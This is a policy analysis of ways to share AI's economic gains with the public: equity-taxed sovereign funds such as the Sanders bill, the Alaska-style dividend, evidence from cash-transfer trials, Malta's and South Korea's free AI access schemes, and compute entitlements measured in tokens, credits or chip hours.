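Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also applies it to every later issue of shares, which could affect future investment more than the original transfer does. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and it raises $1 billion from new investors. For each share it sells, it must give another to the fund. If the company is then worth $11 billion, the new investors own $1 billion of it and the fund owns $5.5 billion. That leaves the old private owners with $4.5 billion, down from $5 billion. They would break even only if the new money added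 $2 billion to the company's value.

The tax falls on ordinary returns as well as on the windfall. The investors from the introduction need $100 million a year to make a data centre worth building. If it earns $250 million, giving up half still leaves them $125 million, so they build it. If it earns $150 million, they keep only $75 million, so they put their money elsewhere. If a tax office could measure the windfall, it could tax that alone, and the investors would build the data centre in both cases.

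Some critics also object to Sanders's plan on principle. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property" (The Next Web, 2026). Sanders responds in the bill's findings that AI gets its value from books, art, computer code and conversations that belong to humanity.

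That is a reason for the public to get something, but it doesn't help determine whether the right share is 5% or 50%. Governments also tax plenty of things they never owned. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the constitutionality of a compulsory transfer. A government that planned its budget around the fund could then wait years for the courts to decide whether the transfer was constitutional.

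### Shares bought with public money

A state can also ask for shares when it invests. The US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 under a law that subsidises chip factories, and by July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400%, according to Axios. The gain came from one investment during a boom in chip shares, so it is weak evidence of how the next investment will do.

Lee Jae-myung, now South Korea's president, proposed something similar in early 2025. He suggested that if the country created a company like the chipmaker Nvidia and the public owned 30% of it, people could rely less on taxes. In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne argued in *The Inequality of Wealth* (2024) for a sovereign wealth fund to spread ownership of capital more widely. So far, Britain has a £500 million fund to support domestic AI start-ups, which the government launched in 2026. Even if it paid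 out 4% of its value each year, the 69 million residents would get about 29 pence each, so the fund can serve as industrial policy but is too small to pay a meaningful dividend.

### Taxes

A country of 10 million people with no large AI company of its own can tax the profits that AI companies and their customers earn within its borders, but it cannot order OpenAI to issue it shares. To raise the $2.4 billion, a 20% tax would need to apply to $12 billion of profit each year. Taxes are also paid in money, so the state can pay a dividend in the first year.

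Some AI companies have no profits to tax. Fortune (2026) cites a projection that OpenAI would lose $14 billion in 2026. A share price reflects profits that investors expect later, so a government that takes shares can benefit from gains that a profit tax would miss for years. Taxing computing hardware or the tokens that companies sell would also raise money from unprofitable companies, and would fit more naturally with a compute entitlement.

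Fortune draws a harsher conclusion from the losses, arguing that a public stake in such companies amounts to a bailout. That is a fairer description of a government buying shares to save a failing company than of the two American proposals, under which the state would pay nothing for the shares. The Sanders bill also forbids using the fund's money to rescue AI companies. Politicians might still be reluctant to let a company fail, or to regulate it strictly, once voters' payments depended on its share price.

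### Turning shares into payments

The Sanders fund might not have the cash for the $1,000 payment. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. If the fund's managers chose not to sell any, the cash would have to come from dividends on its shares. Large US companies pay dividends of a little over 1% of their market value a year on average, and some AI companies pay none. At 1%, a $7 trillion fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $206 per person.

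To cover the other $280 billion, the fund could sell shares after all, which would reduce its stake in the industry below half. It could also use its votes to press companies into paying larger dividends, which would leave them less to invest. Or the Treasury could borrow the money, which the public would repay through future taxes.

No one would have a right to the $1,000 either. Congress would decide by law how to divide the money between direct payments and other purposes such as health care, education and housing. In an op-ed for The Information, *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, the investor Scott Stanford complains that none of the current proposals explains how a citizen would receive any money. He is largely right about the Sanders bill, which has detailed rules on who may sit on the fund's governing commission but none on who receives a payment or how large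 it is.

A fund keeps its purchasing power only if its payout rate is no higher than its return after inflation. If it earns 4% after inflation and pays out 5%, it will lose about a fifth of its purchasing power in 25 years. That may be acceptable if the present generation is the one AI puts out of work, but a government should make that choice deliberately.

### Paying through a fall in share prices

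The Congressional Research Service points out that investment booms in new technologies have often ended in sharp falls in share prices. After the dot-com boom, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, lost about 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

Suppose the country of 10 million already has a $60 billion fund that pays out 4% a year. If the fund permanently loses a quarter of its value, its payments will depend on which value the 4% applies to. The table ignores any further change in the fund.

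| Years after the fall | 4% of the latest value | 4% of the average over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $240 | $240 |
| 1 | $180 | $228 |
| 2 | $180 | $216 |
| 3 | $180 | $204 |
| 4 | $180 | $192 |
| 5 | $180 | $180 |

Averaging gives households time to adjust, but it also takes an extra $120 per resident, or $1.2 billion, out of a fund that has just lost $15 billion. The Sanders bill averages the month-end values of a single year, so a lasting fall in prices would have almost its full effect on payments within about a year.

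Sanders's office promises that in a downturn "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would lose no money of its own, because it paid nothing for the shares, but a fund that owns half of each company would take half of every loss. If the shares fell by a quarter, the $1,030 payment would drop to about $770.

The usual remedy is to sell some of the AI shares and buy a wider range of investments. This helps less than it once did in the United States, where eight large technology companies with major AI activities, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service. A small country could spread its money across many national markets instead.

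There is a good argument for keeping at least some of the AI shares. If AI replaces a great many workers, the companies that make it will probably be worth far more, and the dividend will rise just when people need it. If AI falls short of expectations, the dividend will fall, but more people will still have their jobs. This protection fails if a crash in AI shares causes a recession, since people would then lose wages and dividend income at the same time.

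A dividend that comes straight from tax revenue needs a cash reserve. If the country's $2.4 billion could fall by half for three years in a row, keeping the payment at $240 would take a reserve of $3.6 billion. The government could build that up in nine years by paying $200 a head at first and saving the other $40. It could instead let the payment vary with revenue and warn people from the start not to count on it for rent.

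### Who qualifies

With a fixed budget, every exclusion raises the payment for everyone else. Suppose 2 million of the 10 million residents are children. If only adults qualify, each receives $300 instead of $240, but a couple with two children gets $600 instead of $960. Paying children the same as adults moves money towards families with children, who are on average poorer per person. If the state instead excludes 1 million residents who are not citizens, the payment rises only to about $267, and people who pay the country's taxes miss out.

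Alaska pays children and adults the same amount. It requires a full calendar year of residence and an intention to stay, so people can't collect the dividend by moving there just before it is paid. South Korea is running a trial in selected rural counties, where every eligible resident receives 150,000 won a month, roughly $100, as credit to spend locally. The trial is funded from ordinary public budgets and is unrelated to AI. Requiring residents to spend the credit locally keeps money in places that are losing population, but it makes the payment worth less than cash to anyone who would rather shop elsewhere or save.

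A government also has to decide how the dividend affects tax and other benefits. If it counts as taxable income, someone with a marginal tax rate of 40% keeps $144 of the $240, while someone too poor to pay income tax keeps it all. If it counts as income for means-tested benefits, a poor family may lose as much in housing support as it gains. Automatic payments reach more people than payments that require an application.

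### How a dividend competes with public services

Alaska has paid a dividend from its oil-funded Permanent Fund since 1982. Recent payments have varied widely. Sanders's bill lists $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

Politics explains most of those swings. For decades the state paid dividends by a formula based on the fund's earnings, while oil taxes paid for public services. When the oil price collapsed, the state could no longer afford both. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend has to compete for funding every year like other state programmes. In 2018 Alaska began drawing on the fund to pay for general government as well, under a rule that now limits the draw to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. Legislators have since argued almost every year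 over how much of the draw should go to residents and how much to schools and other services.

Alaska has been spending more of the annual draw from its fund on public services than on dividends. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund at more than $89 billion. A 5% draw would be about $4.5 billion, or roughly $6,000 for each of about 740,000 residents, and somewhat less if based on the fund's five-year average value. In 2025 each eligible person received a dividend of $1,000.

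Whether residents lose from a smaller dividend depends on who they are. Alaska has no state income tax or general state sales tax, so cutting the dividend helps pay for services that other states fund with those taxes. Taking $1,000 from everyone's dividend costs a fisherman who earns $20,000 a year 5% of his income and a surgeon who earns $400,000 0.25%. An income tax that raised the same amount would leave most poor families better off than the cut would. But if schools or clinics would otherwise close, poor families may lose more from the closures than from the smaller dividend.

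The country with $2.4 billion will face the same argument every year, since cutting its dividend from $240 to $140 would free $1 billion for services. It could fix the split in advance, for example with a law that gives half to dividends and half to services. This would make payments more predictable, but a later parliament could change the law, and a split that made sense in a boom might look indefensible when hospitals were short of money.

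### What cash does to people's lives

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) found no clear change in the share of Alaskans with jobs after the state's dividend began, although many people worry that a dividend would lead recipients to stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend. The share of Alaskans who worked part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Their explanation is that some people worked less, while the money that residents spent in local businesses created work for others.

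Larger payments did reduce work in the American trial that Sam Altman backed, which the research group OpenResearch ran in Texas and Illinois. The trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. They were also 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. They spent most of the freed time on leisure.

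A German trial found no such drop. It paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with about 1,600 others. Recipients kept working about as much as before, and reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction (Bernhard et al., 2025). With so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a change of an hour or so a week, so it does not contradict the American result. The Germans all lived alone and had middling incomes, while many of the Americans were parents, for whom an hour at home may be worth more.

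These trials can't show what a national scheme would do. A thousand recipients scattered across two states were too few to change rents, wages or the number of jobs in local shops. They also knew the money would stop after three years, which was a good reason not to quit a job. A donor funded the payments, so they didn't raise taxes or take money from schools.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each poor household in selected villages, reaching more than 10,500 households. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports the effects across 653 villages. The money equalled more than 15% of the local economy, yet prices barely rose. Neighbours who had received nothing also became better off, because recipients spent more at local businesses. Each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50. However, the money came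 from foreign donors, so it added to local spending without reducing any of it. A government that funds a dividend by taxing firms at home also removes some spending from its own economy.

A second GiveDirectly trial in Kenya compared payment schedules. Some villages were promised about $22.50 per adult each month for 12 years, others received the same monthly amount for two years, and others received roughly the two-year total at once. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income* that people with the lump sum or the 12-year promise started more businesses than those with two years of monthly payments. A lump sum can pay for a sewing machine or some livestock, and a long promise makes it safer to save up for such things. By that logic, $240 once a year might be more useful than $20 a month to someone who finds it hard to save, and less useful to someone who runs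 out of food before payday.

All of these payments were large compared with what the country of 10 million could afford. The American trial paid $12,000 a year, 50 times as much as $240. If the effect on work shrank in proportion, people receiving $240 a year would work about a minute and a half less each week. The gains in health and peace of mind would probably be small too.

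## Designing free public access to AI

In May 2026 Malta began offering residents a free year of a paid AI assistant, either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Copilot, if they pass a two-hour course. South Korea plans to open a free service called "AI for All" to everyone on 15 December 2026. Malta buys a finished foreign product, while Korea gives its own companies money and computing power to run mostly Korean models.

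| | Malta | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| What residents get | ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Copilot | Chatbots and agents from three groups of Korean companies |
| Condition | A two-hour course | None |
| Limit on use | Whatever the subscription allows | None, according to the government |
| Length | One year | Open-ended, with funding voted each year |
| Population | About 540,000 | About 51 million |

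### The Korean service and its launch

The science ministry chose three groups from six applicants in August, as Nam reported in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (2026). The phone companies SK Telecom and KT each lead one, and Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk, leads the third. Each group must provide a general chatbot and agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as making a booking or filing a form.

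The three groups will reach people in different ways. Kakao will put its assistant inside KakaoTalk, so users won't need a new app. SK Telecom will also take requests by phone and text message, for people who struggle with apps and websites, according to Nam's *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026). KT will add its assistant to sites people already visit, such as the web portal Daum and the property site Zigbang.

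In early December, the test version of South Korea's public AI service was still open only to people connected with the project, according to 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시*. *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reported that the companies were doing their final checks. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet on 1 December that the service might not reach its finished form until the end of 2027.

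Reports give different dates for the start of testing because the schedule slipped. In July the ministry planned a test version for September, but in early September the three operators gave dates between late September and mid-October. The closed test began on 16 October, with staff from the companies and public agencies as the first users, according to *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입* (유, 2026). Two months of testing by insiders is a short trial for a service that will handle tax questions nationwide.

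### What each programme costs

If all 540,000 people in Malta passed the course and the government paid the US list price of $240, the subscriptions would cost $130 million. The actual cost should be well below that, since many residents won't take the course and the government can negotiate the price.

Korea's draft budget for 2027 set aside 250 billion won for AI for All. *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까* (안, 2026) quotes a ministry official's breakdown: 170 billion won to rent about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips, 30 billion for the three groups to share equally, and 50 billion to develop more agents. The total is $188 million, or $3.70 per resident, at about 1,330 won to the dollar, the rate used in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026). ChatGPT Plus for every Korean would cost $12.2 billion at list price, 65 times as much.

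That comparison makes the Korean approach look cheaper than it is. The budget pays for a service that about 10 million people can use each day, not for 51 million subscriptions, so it comes to $18.80 per daily user. It also excludes what the companies spend. Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, writes that the government will cover nationwide operating costs from 2027, but Nam says it will cover only part of them. Nam's account fits better with the terms the ministry published in July, which required operators to match the state's support with their own investment.

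The largest omission is the cost of creating the models. Korea will spend another 4.6 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, on chips, data and researchers for a model meant to rank among the world's best, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (김, 2026). That project is separate from AI for All, so at most part of its cost should be counted towards the chatbot. But a smaller country could not copy the plan, because a programme that costs $68 per person in Korea would cost $6,400 per person in Malta. It would also cost more than the entire $2.4 billion windfall of the country of 10 million.

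A small country can still run a service on a model that someone else has built, but it must rent or buy the chips. Korea's budget works out to 85 million won ($64,000) to rent one B200 for a year. Korea earlier bought 13,000 high-performance chips for 1.46 trillion won, or about 112 million won each, according to the OECD. A year's rent is about three-quarters of that price. Buying looks cheaper for a service that will last several years, though the owner also has to pay for electricity and staff, and chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out.

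### How many people the chips can serve

For the first months, the Korean government is providing 512 B200 chips, about one for every 100,000 residents. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how much each person uses the service.

Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, made an estimate from Nvidia's own benchmark, in which one B200 produces about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model. The model, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Nam assumed that each user asks four questions a day and gets answers of 500 tokens, which makes 2,000 tokens a day. Demand at the busiest time is six times the daily average, and the service needs enough chips for that peak. The calculation is:

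**Daily users = chips × tokens per second × 86,400 ÷ (tokens per user per day × 6)**

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With 256 chips, the number Nam expected each operator to get, the answer is 18.4 million people. With 512, it is 36.9 million, or nearly three-quarters of the population.

The answer falls quickly under less favourable assumptions. SK Telecom's main model has 688 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the one in the benchmark. Larger models run more slowly, though not in proportion to their size, because many use only part of their network for each token. The table uses a quarter of the benchmark speed for a larger model. Agents also produce far more text than chatbots, because they plan, search and check their work before they answer.

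| Model and use | Tokens per user per day | Daily users, 512 chips | Daily users, 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium model, short answers | 2,000 | 36.9 million | 144 million |
| Large model, short answers | 2,000 | 9.2 million | 36 million |
| Large model, long answers | 10,000 | 1.8 million | 7.2 million |
| Large model, agent tasks | 50,000 | 370,000 | 1.4 million |

The ministry's figure is close to the third row. An official said that about 2,000 chips could serve 10 million people a day (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*), or 5,000 users per chip, compared with 72,000 in Nam's estimate. The ministry's figure is safer for planning because it leaves room for larger models and longer answers.

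At the ministry's ratio, the first 512 chips could serve about 2.6 million people a day. Each of the three groups wants 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. If all three succeeded, the chips would be enough only if no more than about one in six of those users used the service on any given day.

Reports also disagree on the number of chips. 서 (2026) says in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡* that each group gets 512, which would triple the capacity, while Nam says the groups share 512. The shared figure is more likely, because the July plan offered two operators 256 chips each, also 512 in total.

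### Foreign or domestic models

President Lee Jae-myung argues for Korean models on security grounds. He told the cabinet that Koreans should manage and use their own data, and cited a breach involving Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). A domestic service keeps conversations out of foreign hands, but Korean companies can be breached too. A country that buys from abroad can get some of the same protection by requiring the supplier to store data locally.

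The other motive is to help Korean AI companies. At least half of the models in the service must be independently trained Korean models, and at least 30% of use must go to Korean models from companies other than the operator. Han describes the rule as 50% plus another 30%, which would leave at most a fifth for foreign models. Han quotes Pranab Baruah, a policy analyst, who calls the scheme "essentially an industrial policy". If so, part of the $188 million is spent on helping Korean companies grow, and a finance ministry should not count that part as a benefit to residents.

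The quotas have drawbacks. SK Telecom's existing AI app has more than 10 million monthly users and includes a chatbot that runs on foreign models. Nam reports in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026) that the company will shut down that chatbot when it relaunches the app for AI for All, so some users will lose a free service. Naver, Korea's largest mobile platform, stayed out of the project, reportedly because the deadline was tight and it didn't want to be forced to use competitors' models.

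Free public assistants can also hurt the start-ups that a government hopes to encourage. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University whom 김 quotes, wants the state to build as few chatbots as possible and to buy commercial Korean services instead. Start-ups could then cite the government as their first customer. AI for All partly fits his proposal, since private companies run it, but any start-up outside the three groups has to compete with a subsidised service that is free to users.

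One such start-up, a Korean company based in Silicon Valley, makes Pickle, an agent that books restaurants and phones customer service lines for its users. Pickle attracted more than 400,000 monthly users in a little over 40 days. The government is considering vouchers to promote competition, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격* (2026). If residents could spend them with any approved company, Pickle could compete on equal terms with Kakao.

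### How good the model has to be

Bae says the Korean service performs almost 90% as well as some foreign companies' paid versions. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what test was used. A model that scores 81 where another scores 90 might seem just as good to someone who wants a recipe but be useless to someone who needs working code.

Small differences in quality matter more for agents than for conversation, because errors accumulate. If filing a tax form takes 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete the form correctly 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). At 95% per step, it will succeed only 36% of the time. A weaker model may be fine for conversation, but an agent that submits forms needs either a better model or a person who checks the result.

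The companies seem to know they can't win on quality alone. A Kakao vice-president told reporters in September that Korean services would struggle for now to beat American ones on performance, and that Kakao would aim for convenience instead. KT's representative said at the same briefing that general search and conversation would not be enough to attract users.

A country that buys subscriptions avoids this problem because the supplier keeps improving the product. Malta's residents get new versions of ChatGPT when paying customers elsewhere do. The government needs to write access to new versions into the contract, since a company could otherwise move its best model to a more expensive plan halfway through the year.

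### What a public assistant adds to the free ones

Good chatbots are already free, so a government that pays for another one should be able to explain what residents gain. In Malta, the paid plan gives residents more use, access to stronger models and no advertising. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in early 2026, it put them in the free version and the cheapest paid plan, but not in Plus. The resident in the earlier example valued these three benefits at $90 a year.

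Korea's answer is less convincing on quality. Bae acknowledges that matching the free versions of foreign chatbots would be pointless, and says the advantage is getting something close to a paid version for free. But the free foreign versions may also be 90% as good as the paid ones. If so, someone who already uses free ChatGPT gains little from the Korean chatbot except unlimited use.

The link to government systems is more valuable. A foreign chatbot can explain how to apply for a certificate, while the Korean agents are supposed to help people obtain it. The state could make this possible without funding a chatbot, by opening its systems to any agent that meets its security rules, including Pickle and ChatGPT, and letting residents choose. Other organisations have restricted agents because they worry about identity checks, personal data and who is responsible for mistakes. A government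 could settle those questions for its own services, probably for much less than it costs to run a national chatbot.

The best argument for a public assistant is that it could reach people who don't use AI. The Korean government estimates that 23 million people, or 44.5% of the population, use generative AI, which leaves about 28 million who don't. Free AI websites already exist, so another one is unlikely to attract many of these people, but SK Telecom's phone line might. At the ministry's ratio of 5,000 users per chip, a phone service for 2 million people a day would need 400 chips, which would cost about $26 million a year to rent. Converting speech to text and back would add to that cost.

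Even people who start using the service may not gain much from it. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026) points out that a government can provide access by deciding to, but the effects depend on how AI affects people's jobs and the decisions others make about them.

### A course as the price of entry

Malta's course might teach people to write better requests and to be wary of mistakes that AI states confidently. It also screens out people who don't want the subscription, so the government doesn't pay for accounts that nobody opens. But it may put off people with little free time or confidence, who are often the people a public scheme is most meant to reach.

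The course takes up people's time, which is easy to overlook. In the earlier example of a national contract, half of the 10 million residents wanted the paid version, and a contract for everyone created $180 million of value. If each resident had to take a two-hour course first, those 5 million would take it and the others would not. At $15 an hour, the time they spent would be worth $150 million, leaving only $30 million of the gain. The requirement makes sense only if people learn something useful from the course.

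It also wouldn't save the government much. People who used to pay full price would willingly sit through two hours to save $240, so the supplier would still need the same $570 million to replace its lost sales, now paid as $114 for each of 5 million accounts.

A voluntary course would avoid the waste. Another option is to let people skip it if they pass the test at the end.

### Limits on use

A service with a fixed number of chips can't be unlimited. When demand exceeds capacity, users must wait longer or the operator must switch them to a smaller model. Both are also forms of rationing, but users can't see them or plan around them.

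A few heavy users could take up most of the capacity. Someone who runs an agent all day to write software might use a million tokens, the same as 500 people who each ask four short questions. Even at the benchmark speed, with the same daily peaks, 512 chips could support only about 74,000 of these heavy users. Nam warns that free and unlimited access could attract them, since they now pay for foreign services.

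A better design would guarantee unlimited ordinary conversation and set a generous monthly limit on agent tasks. Tasks that aren't urgent could run at night, when most of the chips would otherwise be idle. Under Nam's assumption that peak demand is six times the average, five-sixths of capacity goes unused over a day, so running these tasks at night would cost very little.

From about March 2027, the Korean ministry expects to give more money for chips to the groups whose services people use most. This rewards popular services, but if usage is measured in tokens, an operator could also raise it by making answers longer. The number of people who return each week would be a better measure.

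### Advertising and personal data

Advertising could pay for part of a public assistant, but it would weaken the reason for having one, because most people can already get a free chatbot with advertisements.

An agent can influence what people buy through its recommendations, so banning banner advertisements would not remove the problem. KT's partners include the fashion retailer Musinsa, and Kakao's include Shinhan Bank. Kakao has filed a trademark for an agent that covers financial advice and mobile payments. If a user asks such an agent for the best savings account, its operator has a commercial reason to have it suggest a partner's. A government that funds the service could ban paid recommendations and have auditors test whether the agent suggests partners more often than it should.

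Lee has suggested adding a "data dividend" to free access, which would reward people who share records of how they use the service. He wants the rewards to grow with use, because use makes the system better. This could pay people fairly for something valuable, but a payment that rose with each conversation would encourage them to generate worthless conversations, perhaps using another chatbot. It would also appeal most to people who need the money, who would then give up more of their privacy than richer users. A flat payment to everyone who agrees to share their records would avoid the first problem but not the second.

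### How long the promise lasts

A free year is long enough for people to find out whether the paid version is useful to them, and to build up a history of conversations and habits they would not want to lose. When the year ends, a Maltese resident must pay, go back to a free version or hope the government renews the offer.

The supplier benefits when people start paying after a free trial, and a government should use that in negotiations. If 1 million of the 10 million residents in the running example started paying $240 a year, the company would gain $240 million in annual sales. In return, a government could ask for a lower price, a fixed renewal price and a way for people to take their records to another company.

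A government that offers permanent access will probably be overpaying by the end of a five-year contract signed at today's price, because the price of AI of a given quality has been falling. It could commit to the benefit for five years but invite new bids for the contract each year.

### Other ways to provide access

Singapore's 2026 budget announced a smaller version of Malta's approach, giving six months of free premium AI tools to citizens who take selected training courses. Six months of access costs less than a full year and still gives people time to judge the product.

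Estonia started with schools, launching its AI Leap programme in September 2025 for about 20,000 pupils in two upper-secondary years and training their teachers. A country of 10 million might have 200,000 pupils in those years, and subscriptions for them at $60 each would cost $12 million. Starting with pupils also makes it easier to find out whether the tools help, since schools already measure what pupils learn.

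In India, companies have paid for free public access to AI. From November 2025, OpenAI gave a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, to anyone in the country who signed up, and Indian phone companies offered their customers free subscriptions to Google's and Perplexity's assistants. The companies were competing for future customers in a market of 1.4 billion people. A country of 10 million is a less attractive market, but its government should still ask what companies would provide for free before it agrees to pay.

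Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a public AI model, Apertus, in September 2025. They published the model with its training data and code, so any government can inspect it and run it without paying for a licence. Apertus is close to what the Bertelsmann Stiftung means by public AI.

Apertus would be cheap to run. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the same as the model in Nvidia's benchmark. If it ran at the same speed, 100 chips could give short answers to 7.2 million people a day. Renting the chips would cost about $6.4 million a year, or 64 cents per resident in a country of 10 million. However, Apertus trailed the best commercial models when it came out, and a government would still have to add web search, an app and technical support. It is a realistic basis for a simple public assistant, or a fallback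 if a commercial supplier raises its prices, but few people who use ChatGPT would switch to it.

### The options for the country with $2.4 billion

The country of 10 million can combine any of these schemes with cash. The table shows how much would be left for an equal dividend after paying for each scheme. The last row assumes a public service for 5 million people a day, with 1,000 chips at the Korean rent and other costs in the same proportion as in the Korean budget.

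| Scheme | Cost per year | Cash left per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions for everyone at the $240 list price | $2.4 billion | $0 |
| Subscriptions for everyone at a bulk price of $60 | $600 million | $180 |
| Subscriptions at $114 for the 5 million who pass a course | $570 million | $183 |
| A public service on Korean lines | $94 million | $231 |

The public service costs so little per person that it could be a better use of the money than cash without being very good. Each of its 5 million users would need to get $19 a year more value from it than from the free chatbots they could use instead. The Korean figures leave out what the companies contribute, and if including that doubled the cost, the extra value would need to be $38.

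Beating the bulk subscription is harder. At $60 per resident, the subscriptions in the earlier example are worth $150 million more to residents than they cost. To match that, the public service would have to be worth $244 million, or $49 per user. A pricing trial like the one suggested for subscriptions could show whether it is worth that much.

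## Designing a compute entitlement

If a government gives residents computing capacity instead of a chatbot, they can choose what to run, but the government has to define what each person owns. Sam Altman has sketched the idea twice. His 2024 version would give people a slice of the computing power behind a future model called GPT-7. Its appeal, as Business Insider quoted him, was that "You own like part of the productivity". According to TechSpot, he gave no further detail, so it was unclear how big the slice would be or whether it would carry over to GPT-8.

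### A trillion tokens or a billion

In July 2025, Altman gave the comedian Theo Von a numerical example on This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). He imagined the world generating 20 quintillion tokens a year (a quintillion is a billion billion), with 12 quintillion going to the ordinary market and the other eight shared equally among the world's 8 billion people. Altman said that this gave everyone a trillion tokens, and Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* repeats the figure. But 8 quintillion divided by 8 billion is one billion. He was making up the numbers as he went and called the idea crazy, so the mistake is weak evidence about his judgement, but a billion tokens would be a very different benefit from a trillion.

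A trillion tokens per person per year would let everyone on Earth use AI almost as heavily as OpenAI's own biggest user, who uses about 100 billion a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. A billion a year is 2.7 million a day, which an agent writing software could use up within hours if the text it rereads at each step counts towards the total. But someone who asks a chatbot four short questions a day, as in Nam's estimate for Korea, would need about 1,370 years to use up a billion.

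The cost differs just as much. China Mobile sells an agent with 50 million tokens a month for a little over 60 yuan, according to 高 and 胡 (2026). At that price, and at seven yuan to the dollar, a billion tokens cost about $170 and a trillion about $170,000. A trillion for everyone would cost more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year. The country of 10 million could buy each resident about 1.4 billion tokens with its $240 a head, so it could afford the billion-token version, which is the one Altman's arithmetic supports.

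The world could not yet supply even a billion tokens a year to each person. China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to Liu Liehong, the head of its National Data Administration. That is about 36 million a year per resident, so a billion would be roughly 27 times as much. But China's use had grown more than a thousandfold in two years, so the gap could close quickly.

Altman's plan would also be a heavy tax, because it takes 40% of all AI output. Suppose a company spends $70 on chips and electricity to produce tokens it sells for $100. If it must give away 40% of them, it sells the rest for $60 and loses $10. It would have to raise its prices or build less. A tax on the windfall would leave the company with a profit, and the state could use the revenue to buy tokens.

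### Choosing a unit

A token is a poor unit for a legal right because tokens from different models differ in cost and usefulness. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects prices to range from nothing to about $150 per million tokens, depending on speed and intelligence. At $150 per million, $240 buys 1.6 million tokens, about a thousandth of what it buys at China Mobile's price. A law that guaranteed "a billion tokens" without setting a quality standard would let the supplier provide the cheapest tokens.

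Companies that sell access to several models get around this with credits. Tencent Cloud's *Personal Token Plan Credit Deduction Rules* multiply each kind of token by a coefficient:

**Credits = (cached input × a + new input × b + output × c) ÷ 1,000,000**

Input is the text a user sends, output is the text the model writes, and cached input is text the system has already processed. The coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* determine how much use a credit covers. If a supplier doubled all three, the same number of credits would cover half as much use. A government that uses credits should therefore fix the coefficients in the contract or have a regulator approve changes.

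Chip hours are easier to define. In mid-October 2026, customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, an older Nvidia chip, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, $240 buys about 88 hours. Few residents could use a bare chip, so most would need a company to run a model on it for them. The law would also have to specify what happens when the chip becomes obsolete.

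The state could instead give each resident $240 of credit to spend with any approved supplier at its normal prices. Or it could grant each resident a share of capacity, such as one ten-millionth of everything a national data centre produces. With shares, the state never owes more compute than the chips can deliver, but residents can't know in advance how much they will get.

### What falling prices do to each unit

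The choice of unit matters so much because AI prices are falling very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. If that rate continues, $240 of tokens at today's level of capability will be worth about $18 in a year and $1.42 in two.

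| A claim worth $240 today | Value after one year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of tokens of a given capability | $18 | The price falls 13-fold |
| 88 hours on an H100 | $240 | Chip rents hold steady |
| $240 of credit | $240 | None; it buys 13 times as many of the same tokens |
| Fixed share of the industry's capacity | $624 | Capacity grows 2.6-fold and rents hold steady |
| Fixed share of the industry's capacity | $312 | Capacity grows 2.6-fold and rents halve |

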